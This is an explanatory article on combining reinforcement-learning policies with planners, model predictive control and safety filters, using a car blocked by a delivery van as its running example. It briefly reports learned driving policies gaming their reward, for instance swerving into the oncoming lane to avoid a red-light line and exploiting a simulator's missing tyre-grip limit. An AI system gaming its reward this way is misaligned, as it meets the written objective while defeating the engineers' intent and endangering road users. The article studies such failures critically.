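# Combining reinforcement learning agents with planners and rules in safety-critical operation

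## Learned policies, planners and rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Researchers have used it to play board games, drive cars in simulation and relieve overloaded lines in models of power grids. In older approaches to such tasks, an engineer writes a rule, designs a controller or programs a planner that works out the consequences of each option. The learned and engineered approaches have different weaknesses when a wrong decision can injure people or cut off a city's electricity. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to combine the two and describes their strengths as nearly orthogonal, meaning that each tends to do well what the other does badly.

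A *learned policy* is the trained network that maps the agent's observations to actions. *Conventional methods* are planners, optimisers, feedback controllers and sets of rules that engineers write rather than train with rewards. A *combined system* joins a learned policy to one or more conventional methods and includes the logic that decides which action the machine carries out. For example, the Simplex architecture switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a loss of safety, while a safety filter blocks or alters individual actions.

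A single traffic situation can show how the methods differ. A car is driving along a street with one lane in each direction, and a stopped delivery van blocks its lane. To pass the van, the car has to cross the centre line and drive in the oncoming lane for a few seconds.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the world is in a *state* $s_t$ and the agent takes an *action* $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

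Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Their design illustrates these terms. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. The network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, along with the 200 nearest pieces of road and the car's own speed and next two waypoints. The van would appear as a large box with a speed of zero. An action pairs one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles, giving 91 combinations. The reward adds 0.25 points for each waypoint and subtracts up to $1+0.1v$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second, with smaller terms for comfort, lane position and staying in motion.

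Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the reward for reaching a waypoint ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G\mid s_0=s]$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The car behind the van pulls out if doing so now has a higher $Q$ than waiting.

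Nobody can compute these values exactly for a street full of traffic, so deep reinforcement learning approximates them with neural networks. One network is the policy. Another, or a second output of the same one, is the *critic*, which estimates the value. Both start with random weights, and the policy at first drives badly. A basic form of the critic's correction, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, set out for grid engineers, is

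$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,[\,r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket measures how far the old estimate missed. The training algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

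This training requires far more experience than anyone could safely gather on a road, so it is done in simulators. Sisask and colleagues trained their two networks on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving, which took eight to ten days each on a single graphics processor. They used *self-play*, in which copies of one policy controlled all the moving vehicles in the scene.

The engineer thus supplies a simulator and a reward but no instructions about vans, and the training proves nothing about the resulting policy. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, point out that PPO and similar algorithms have no formal way to establish that a policy will reach its goal, so engineers can generally only test for it. Kungurtsev, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, argue that guarantees of safe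 operation must come from outside probabilistic learning. They do not prove this, and Reiter and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with probabilistic guarantees. Still, ordinary PPO training alone does not guarantee that a policy will reach its goal. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this gap to reinforcement learning's early development on games and other discrete problems, where the question of stability does not arise.

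A learned policy can fail even in familiar surroundings, because training optimises the reward as written. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the entering lane and penalised cars for touching it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a different simulator and found that in about 16% of them the policy had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the line.

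### Rules and feedback controllers

An if-then rule is the simplest conventional method. One of the 35 rules in *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a driving system, is roughly to change to the left lane if a non-automobile obstacle lies within *x* metres ahead and the left lane is clear. Exceptions cancel the action when it is unsafe or impossible. The engineer has to set *x*, define "clear" and supply a perception system that detects both conditions correctly. Given correct inputs, the action follows from the written rules, and an inspector can trace it line by line.

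As worded, however, this rule would not apply to a van, because a van is an automobile and overtaking a vehicle is a separate condition. If oncoming cars keep the other lane occupied, the exception applies at every step, and the car waits until the traffic clears unless another rule limits the wait.

A feedback controller works on numbers instead of conditions. It measures the gap between the actual and desired values of some quantity and applies a correction. To hold a car at speed $v_d$, for example, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) uses a desired acceleration of $-k(v-v_d)$, where $v$ is the car's current speed and $k$ is a positive constant, so the car slows when it is going too fast. The engineer supplies the target, the constant and usually a simplified model of the machine. Engineers can then use control theory to prove that the system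 settles at its target, provided the model is accurate and, for many designs, the system starts near enough to its operating point.

This kind of stability does not help a car get past a van blocking its lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a widely used car-following formula, keeps the car on the centre of its lane at a safe distance from whatever is in front. Behind the van, it brings the car smoothly to rest and holds it there, which fully meets its target. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a benchmark that includes ten simulated scenes of each of four types: construction zones, accident sites, parked cars to edge around, and parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane. A car that stays stuck scores zero, and IDM scored zero on all four types.

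### Planners that look ahead

A planner predicts the outcomes of several courses of action and picks one. One example is PDM-Closed, which won a 2023 planning competition on the nuPlan driving simulator. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it, the planner assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity for four seconds. It generates 15 candidate trajectories with the car-following formula, scores each for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and executes the best.

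All 15 of PDM-Closed's candidates follow the current lane, some with a small sideways offset. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, who designed the planner, left out lane changes because attempts often ended in collisions while the car was between lanes (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). Without lane changes, PDM-Closed scored 74 out of 100 on interPlan where a small offset was enough to get round a parked car, but 9 on overtaking and 0 at accident sites. It passed in only one of the ten overtaking scenes, the one without oncoming traffic.

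A longer list of candidates would help, but the number of possible candidates grows quickly with the length of the plan. With the 91 actions of the Tartu cars and ten steps per second, one second of driving has about $4\times10^{19}$ possible action sequences, and overtaking a van takes several seconds. Planners that sample sequences at random and simulate each one therefore scale badly with both the length of the plan and the number of controls, as Reiter and colleagues note.

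Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the list with an optimisation problem. From the current state $s$, a solver looks for the controls $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ over the next $N$ steps that solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \bar V(x_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0.$$

Here $f$ is a model that predicts the next state, $\ell$ is the cost of one step, $h$ encodes the limits (stay on the road, keep a distance from the van), and $\bar V$ estimates the cost after the horizon. The machine carries out only the first control, measures the new state, and runs the solver again from there.

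The engineer must supply all of those functions, and fast solvers need them to be smooth. In return, MPC offers the strongest guarantees of any method here. Under suitable conditions on the final state, it can be proved that the system remains stable and that the controller never reaches a state from which no permissible plan exists. These proofs apply to the model $f$. Some allow for a degree of mismatch between the model and the real system, but they cannot cover a driver whose behaviour the model predicts wrongly. *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that a simulated car crashed while overtaking, likely because of a naive prediction of the other vehicle's path.

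There may also be no plan that respects every limit. Engineers commonly respond by turning hard limits into penalties or by ranking them. Xiao and colleagues ranked eight driving rules and tested their optimiser on a case similar to the van problem, with a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and two pedestrians, one of whom had just got out of the parked car. No trajectory satisfied all eight rules. The optimiser then dropped the lowest-ranked rule, the minimum speed, and stopped the car behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under the stated priorities, but the researchers considered that it might not be desirable. The car went round only after they relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well. A similar planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) crosses the dashed line in one scene, passes on the shoulder in another and halts in a third, depending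 on which rule violations are least serious under its ranking.

However, MPC beat reinforcement learning in most of the comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected for systems with a known model, by less than 4% of the cost in two studies and by 16% in a third. Reinforcement learning did better in drone racing and where the model was poor.

### The learned policy behind the van

The Tartu policies had no rule against crossing the centre line. In tests in the CARLA driving simulator, they sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved again. Sisask and colleagues attribute part of their policies' shortfall to heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation. This is consistent with the training, because in self-play the oncoming car runs the same network and has learned to resolve such encounters, whereas CARLA's scripted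 cars have not. The reward may also contribute. At the test settings, a collision at 5 metres per second deducts 1.5 points and reaching the next waypoint adds 0.25, so on those two terms alone, moving off has a positive expected reward only if the chance of a crash is below one in seven.

Learned policies can handle blocked lanes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by self-play in scenes with added parked vehicles, clusters of crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers, which are among the situations interPlan tests. Without a fallback planner, the policy got the top score on interPlan. On val14, nuPlan's set of common scenes, it scored 94.19, against 92.13 for PDM-Closed. The learned planners that did so badly on interPlan in 2024 had mostly learned by imitating recorded human driving, which rarely includes accident sites.

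### Three meanings of "beyond reach"

Engineers often justify a combined system by saying that some situations are beyond the reach of one of its parts. That phrase can refer to three different problems, which need different remedies.

Learned policies can fail in situations unlike anything in their training data, which are called *out of distribution*. The Tartu cars also stopped halfway round tight bends in CARLA although they had enough room, and Sisask and colleagues suspect this is because the map of Tartu has no such bends. Policies generalise beyond their training to some extent, but hardly predictably. The remedy is to train more broadly, as in TerraZero, or to have another method take over.

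Planners and optimisers can also be too slow for the time available. A trained network produces an action in a nearly fixed time, while the time needed to solve a nonlinear MPC problem often has no upper bound. Power grids are a harder case. An operator can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost by switching lines or regrouping the connections inside substations, but choosing the best combination is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the grid. According to van der Sar and colleagues, existing optimisers cope by considering only a few substations, simplifying the physics or treating a changing grid as a single snapshot.

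Finally, the rules may not cover a situation, as with the lane-change rule that excludes automobiles and PDM-Closed, which has no candidate that leaves the lane. The second and third problems are connected, since the usual way to make a planner fast enough is to shorten its list of options, and the planner then cannot perform the removed manoeuvres however much time it has.

These failures also differ in how easily an engineer can notice them. A solver that exceeds its time limit or finds no permissible plan returns an error. When all 15 of PDM-Closed's options end in a collision, off the road or at a standstill, they all score zero. But a network given inputs far outside its training data still returns an acceleration and a steering angle in the usual format.

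## Deciding whether a learned policy may act alone

Before deployment, engineers have to decide how far to trust a learned policy. A policy has sole control if no other method can replace or alter its actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it, whether some limit must hold every time, how much of real operation the training covered, how faithful the simulator is, and whether a better alternative exists for doubtful cases. It makes sense to consider these questions in that order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

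### From the cost of an error to the alternatives

If errors do little harm and the operator can undo them, running the policy and counting its mistakes is a reasonable way to evaluate it. Where errors can injure someone, the count alone may mislead. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared two self-play driving policies in 10,000 simulated scenes. One of them had also learned from a small amount of recorded human driving, and it caused 62 collisions against the other's 213. The gap was much wider for collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, with a count of roughly one against 50.

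Some limits allow no exceptions. Testing can only put an upper bound on a policy's failure rate, and ordinary PPO training doesn't guarantee that the policy will obey these limits, so another component has to enforce them however well the policy scores. The policy may still choose freely among the actions that stay within the limits.

Except for absolute limits, the evidence for letting a policy act alone depends on what its training covered. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the engineers claim the system is safe. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, which engineers can discover by comparing the domain's written definition with the place of use. A rare European sign lies inside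 it, but may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. The network may also miss a sign because of how the engineers tuned the training. Only testing will reveal these last two gaps, and the test data must come from a different source than the training data, because data from the same source is likely to have the same gaps. Developers often assume that training, testing and operation draw on the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

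A policy trained in a simulator will exploit any simulator error that increases its reward. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, the cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road because the simulator did not limit tyre grip, so the researchers added a friction limit. Errors in the simulated behaviour of other people are harder to correct. According to *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the automated driving team at the carmaker Xiaomi, neither rule-based nor replayed traffic responds to a car as real drivers do.

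A weakness in the policy justifies adding a second method only if that method does better in the same situations. Engineers therefore need to test both in the doubtful cases, along with the option of stopping or waiting.

### Looking for the policy's limits

An average score can hide a situation that the policy always gets wrong, so it helps to test the policy on many versions of one situation. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road, with a stop line in front of it, would meet a car on the main road if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the encounters again, the yielding changed in only one of them. The policy had apparently learned to avoid the other car without using the stop line. It would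 have scored perfectly on a collision count, even though a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

The policy was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of cases and usually passed behind them in the rest.

These cars were dealing with copies of themselves or with scripted pedestrians. Testers have to change the other drivers to find out whether a policy can drive only among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which introduced the BehaviorBench benchmark in May 2026, did this systematically. The researchers took the 1,000 scenes with the most interaction from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of recorded human driving. They judged interaction by such things as crossing paths, near misses and the number of road users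 nearby. They then trained policies by self-play for $10^{11}$ agent steps, or about 300 years of driving, where one step is one agent acting for a tenth of a second. One policy had a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and another had extra terms for comfort and lane position.

At intervals during training, the researchers put the current version of each policy in charge of one car. The self-play policy drove the surrounding vehicles in one set of runs, and the car-following formula IDM drove them in the other. With the simple reward, the at-fault collision rate among self-play cars was close to zero at every stage. Among IDM cars it was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily as training went on. The more complex reward produced the same pattern with a wider gap. More training of the same kind evidently would not solve the problem.

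The benchmark's overall scores need more careful interpretation. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping.

| Scenes | Driver under test | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 interactive | Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| 1,000 interactive | PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
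| 1,000 random | Self-play policy | 64.0 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| 1,000 random | PDM-Closed | 66.8 | 63.7 | 56.7 |

In the interactive scenes, the learned policy's score fell 22% when IDM cars replaced cars driven by the same policy. But the score of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which has no training partners to overfit to, also fell 17%. Most of the learned policy's drop may therefore be because IDM traffic is harder to drive in. The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting, and a conventional planner is a useful control in tests like this.

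Cornelisse and colleagues found a smaller gap with different traffic. Their plain self-play policy collided in 1.0% of scenes with copies of itself and in 2.7% with replayed human drivers. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever happens and can hit the test car from behind, so the researchers also separately counted the collisions that the policy caused, which occurred in 2.1% of scenes. Policies trained only against replayed drivers also overfit to their familiar partners, causing collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers and in 0.8–1.2% with copies of themselves.

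Policies outside driving can also do well against what they trained on and badly against something new. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. It then lost 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent trained with self-play. The paper attributes this to overfitting, though the new opponent may simply have been a much stronger player.

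A policy can also fail when the machine responds to its controls differently than it did in training. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration during training by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy could not observe. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in the CARLA simulator and made no meaningful progress. This modest variation was enough to prevent the failure.

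Lorang, Horvath and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to the "Open World"*, introduced harsher changes in CARLA one after another, including a flat tyre, black ice, parked cars and mist, and let the agents retrain after each. When parked cars and black ice first appeared together, a system that combined a planner with separately learned driving skills completed 58% of its trips before any retraining, about 20 times the rate of a plain reinforcement learning agent. Both had already trained on ice and on parked cars, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would handle unfamiliar changes. The plain agent had also driven worse from the start.

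### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose that testers find no failures at all. If the policy fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%. A policy that fails once in 400 trials would still get through 1,000 of them without a failure about 8% of the time.

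The same formula requires about 3 million trials without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a million. If one failure occurs, the number rises to 4.7 million. The policy's true failure rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. Even a policy that fails once in ten million trials has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million.

Encountering even a slightly unusual situation 3 million times on the road takes a long time. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each passing one blocked lane a day, would need about eight years. The fastest simulator described below generates 42 years of driving per hour, so it can produce 3 million nine-second scenes in little more than a minute.

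Unfortunately, the bound applies only to the distribution that the trials come from. Say that a fraction $q$ of real operation is unlike anything in the simulator. The real failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{real}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}+q\,p_{\text{out}},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in situations that the simulator represents and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the others. If one situation in a thousand is of the unfamiliar kind and the policy fails in 1% of those, they alone contribute ten failures per million. Simulated trials can push the bound on $p_{\text{in}}$ as low as anyone likes without affecting this term. The BehaviorBench result is a case in point, since any number of clean trials among self-play cars would have missed the collisions with IDM cars.

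The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand runs through one junction, with small changes in the starting speeds, may amount to little more than one trial repeated. Retraining produces a new policy, and the earlier trials are no longer direct evidence about it.

### The case for sole control

None of this shows that learned policies must generalise badly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* limits its finding to self-play under standard rewards and names an exception, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy among a much more varied population of drivers.

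Their simulator, GigaFlow, placed up to 150 agents at a time on eight synthetic maps, which it stretched, sheared and mirrored at random. One network controlled every agent, but each agent drew its own size, handling and reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. An agent could observe only its own weights, so it could not count on an approaching car to give way. The simulator also added noise and hid some objects from view. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It used more than $10^{12}$ steps, ten times as many as the BehaviorBench experiment. Some skills appeared only late in training, such as merging three streams of traffic around road closures, which all the agents did reliably only after the full $10^{12}$ steps.

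Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, whose traffic it had not encountered in training. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in five of them. They attributed the others to erratic benchmark cars or to scenes that began with a collision already under way. Even if their judgments were somewhat generous, the results are strong evidence that self-play policies can drive among cars that aren't copies of themselves. Five avoidable, at-fault collisions in 44,097 scenes give a 95% upper bound of about 240 per million scenes.

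The paper's best-known figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, is weaker evidence. It comes from GigaFlow's own simulator, where the same policy drove every car and was set to prioritise safety. The paper compares it with the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, but those drivers shared the road with people who drove differently. The work was also done entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception, and the researchers make no claims about physical roads.

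Sisask and colleagues later built on GigaFlow's ideas with public software, one city's map and networks a tenth of the size. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, where GigaFlow's scored 93. The better of their two networks was penalised most often for red lights, stop signs and leaving the road. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow's, so collisions were not the main reason for the lower score. Most of the red-light penalties arose because CARLA and the training simulator have different rules for running a red light. In about 84% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA penalises this if the car has not yet fully entered the junction, while the training simulator penalised only touching the line on red.

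Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of training scenes. On the 200 most interactive test scenes, a plain self-play policy caused collisions with replayed drivers 46% of the time after training on ten scenes, 4.1% after 10,000 and 4.9% after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 50,000 scenes reduced the rate to 2.6%. More variety clearly helps, but in these experiments adding more scenes of the same sort stopped reducing collisions well before the policy was safe.

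The best recent result came from adding crashed cars and construction zones to the training scenes. TerraZero, the policy Wu and colleagues trained this way, scored 70.87 on the interPlan benchmark, where PDM-Closed scored 42. Wu and colleagues point out that the test scenes resemble ones the policy had practised. The benchmark's traffic also follows IDM, as did some of the cars in training. TerraZero is therefore good evidence that engineers can fix a weakness they know about, but not that they have found every weakness.

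*DriveZero* checks its policy's first choice by sampling several alternative actions, simulating each a few steps ahead and adding the critic's estimate of what follows. It replaces the first choice only if an alternative scores better by a set margin. This raised the average score on nuPlan from 93.01 to 93.57. However, the search uses the same reward and critic as training, so a mistake in either can affect both the policy and the check. Xiaomi's team trains the policy by self-play for real-world deployment. Companies still disagree about how much engineered logic a car on the road needs.

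The other argument for sole control is that the conventional planner may perform worse. As the table above shows, PDM-Closed did better than the self-play policy in random scenes but about half as well in interactive ones. A system that switched to PDM-Closed whenever a scene looked difficult would use the weaker of the two in the hardest situations. This is why the combined planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* starts with the rules and switches to the learned policy when they yield no acceptable option.

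That argument depends on which planner is paired with the learned policy, though. Wu and colleagues also list a variant of PDM-Closed that considers 60 candidate trajectories per step and scores 63.66 on interPlan, compared with 42.00 with 15 candidates. They describe this as a trade-off because the extra candidates lower the score on nuPlan's common scenes, but only from 92.28 to 91.60. Before concluding that the rules don't help in hard cases, engineers should check whether the planner had too few candidates to choose from.

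### An air hockey robot and a blocked lane

A learned policy can have sole control of the strokes when a robot arm plays air hockey inside a guarded cell. A bad stroke lets in a goal, and the next rally starts afresh. The guard and mechanical stops keep the arm from reaching a person, whatever the policy does. The main doubt about coverage is whether training includes enough of the ways opponents might play, so the engineers train the policy by self-play and then test it against players not used in training. They can measure the simulator's errors by playing on the real table, which takes minutes and endangers nobody. A weaker conventional player would be no use as a fallback. A few dozen matches are enough evidence to start with.

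A car stuck behind a delivery van risks a fatal collision if it passes in the oncoming lane. Suppose the operator accepts at most one at-fault collision per million such manoeuvres. GigaFlow's Waymax result, among the best available, supports an upper bound of about 240 times that rate, and it covers mostly ordinary driving with simulated drivers. In the most interactive scenes, the best policies of Cornelisse and colleagues still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time, or more than 20,000 per million. The oncoming driver may also behave unlike any of the traffic in these tests.

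The learned policy should not overtake the van on its own. PDM-Closed cannot overtake, but it can wait behind the van, which only delays the car. A sensible arrangement is for the learned policy to propose when to pull out, and for the car to go only if a separate check finds the oncoming lane clear for long enough. Once the car has crossed the centre line, stopping is no longer safe, so by then the fallback must be able to finish the pass or get the car back behind the van.

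## Dividing decisions between the methods

A learned policy can propose when to pass the van while a separate check decides whether the car goes, but there are other ways to divide the work. *Switching*, as in the Simplex architecture, gives one method complete control at a time. *Filtering* lets the policy choose an action but checks that choice. In the other common arrangements, both methods contribute to the same movement. A planner can set goals for the policy, or the policy can set goals or parameters for a controller. The policy's output can also be added to a controller's command or guide a planner's search.

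A component makes the final decision if no other component can change its output before the machine acts on it. If the network makes the final decision, a proof about the planner guarantees little about how the machine will move.

### Subgoals from a planner

A robot that delivers parcels across a city needs a route, and it also has to get past people who aren't on any map. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2025), in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*, gave the route to a planner and the encounters to a learned policy. Their planner divides a map of 200 by 200 metres into 10-centimetre squares and searches it with the A\* algorithm. At each step, A\* expands the square $n$ with the lowest value of

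$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. If $h$ is the straight-line distance, which never overestimates, A\* is certain to find the shortest path on the grid if any path exists.

The system then places a checkpoint every 15 metres along the path. The learned part receives the next two checkpoints and the positions, speeds and types of nearby people and objects, and it picks one of 81 velocities. Its reward includes a bonus for each checkpoint and a penalty for coming too close to a person or object, with a margin that depends on the type. In simulation, the combination reached its goals more often and collided less than the methods the researchers compared it with.

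The learned policy makes the final decision here. The A\* guarantee covers only the path, which the planner computes once per trip from the mapped obstacles. The checkpoints affect the policy's inputs and reward but do not restrict its actions, so a faulty network output can drive the robot into a mapped wall. This arrangement also needs a safety filter where a collision would be serious.

Some systems deliberately let the planner guide the learned policy only loosely. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses A\* to plan a tiny robot's path through a network of blood vessels, but lets the policy leave that path to avoid moving obstacles. *Skill-Nav* (2025) passes waypoints to a learned walking policy for a four-legged robot, so the same policy can work with different planners.

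A slow planner can be a problem during training, which needs millions of steps. For policies that follow trajectories from MPC, Reiter and colleagues describe training with a faster source of trajectories and connecting the MPC optimiser afterwards. The substitute has to produce trajectories similar to the optimiser's, or the policy will receive unfamiliar inputs in operation.

The planner may also set subgoals that the policy cannot reach. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a system in which both layers are learned and the upper one receives a penalty whenever the lower one collides or runs out of time. A conventional planner could use the same signal to mark a route as blocked.

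### Learned choices above a controller

The layers can also be reversed, with a learned policy making a discrete choice and MPC producing the motion. This suits problems with a few distinct solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because a solver that starts near one solution usually won't find the other. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Gottschalk, Gerdts and Piccinini, 2024) describes a system by Landgraf and colleagues in which the agent chooses the side and MPC steers the car without a collision. A nonsensical choice may then make the drive slower or less comfortable, but MPC still enforces its distance limits or reports that it has no plan.

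Gottschalk and colleagues' own system has a similar structure but leaves collision avoidance to the learned agent. Every 20 metres, the agent picks one of five positions across the road as the next waypoint. An optimal controller then steers the car there without any collision limits, because those limits make the optimisation hard to solve. The researchers also trained a neural network to approximate the controller's solutions, which cut the time per stretch of road from 14.5 to 0.7 milliseconds. In a simulated test, the car overtook five slower cars that changed lanes at random, and its centre stayed at least 4.98 metres from theirs. But if the agent picked a waypoint in an occupied lane, the controller would steer the car into another vehicle. The harm a nonsensical choice can cause therefore depends on which limits the controller keeps.

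A learned policy can also set the controller's parameters. The cost function of a model predictive controller weighs aims such as staying on the line and holding the intended speed against each other, and the best weights for a straight differ from the best for a bend. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, first searched automatically for good sets of weights. They accepted only sets that kept the simulated car within its acceleration limits and close enough to the line, and reduced these to 26. Every 1.6 seconds, the agent picks one of these sets based on the next three seconds of the planned path.

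The researchers tested this design with an untrained agent, whose random network weights made its outputs meaningless. The agent still followed a simulated racetrack about as well as an MPC controller tuned by a human expert. After three hours of training, it balanced line and speed errors better than any single set of MPC weights could, including on a track that neither the search nor the training had used.

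Two gaps remain. The researchers checked each set on its own, but switching between stable controllers can produce an unstable system, as well-known examples in control theory show. The untrained agent used only some of the 26 sets, so the test did not cover the worst possible sequence. The weights also include the penalties for exceeding softened limits, so the agent influences how strictly the controller keeps to those limits.

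An agent that can output any weights is riskier, because unsuitable weights can leave the optimiser without a solution. Later work on the same idea, such as *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), still keeps the model and constraints fixed while the weights change. Reiter and colleagues warn that letting learning alter the model and constraints as well reduces safety and explainability.

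A safety filter can also have less to do when a learned policy sets a controller's parameters instead of issuing commands directly. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) builds on a system in which a learned policy directly corrected a robot arm's torques. On arms with many joints, the safety filter was active up to about 70% of the time, so it was doing much of the controlling itself. In the newer design, the network sets the controller's parameters, and the permitted values form a region with flat sides, which makes them simple to check.

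For a robot that helps a disabled person at home, Kungurtsev and colleagues propose a classical planner that chooses tasks in terms the person can understand and an MPC controller that enforces physical limits. Learning would assist both layers without fully controlling either. They set out the mathematics but have not yet tested the system.

### A learned correction with a bound

When a machine's controller works but leaves a persistent error, engineers can train a policy to output a correction and add it to the controller's command. The policy has less to learn than if it controlled the machine alone, and a bound on the correction limits the harm the policy can do.

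The speed controller $-k(v-v_d)$ from earlier shows how. Let $e=v-v_d$ be the error in speed, and let $w$ be a learned correction to the acceleration that never exceeds $b$ in either direction. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-k\,e+w,\qquad |w|\le b.$$

Whenever $|e|$ is larger than $b/k$, the controller's response is stronger than any correction the network can add, so the error shrinks. With $k=0.5$ per second and $b=0.4$ metres per second squared, the error settles within 0.8 metres per second, even if the network is stuck at its maximum output. If the network could add 3 metres per second squared, the error could reach 6 metres per second. But the bound limits error only in the quantity that the controller regulates, and even a small error in speed can matter close to another car.

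It also matters where the correction is added. An MPC controller's action stays within its limits, but adding a correction can push it outside them, which is why Reiter and colleagues list unsafe actions as a disadvantage of this arrangement. *SwingRL* (2026), a controller for crane loads, adds a bounded correction to the target velocity before the conventional gating, saturation and smoothing, so these steps apply to the sum.

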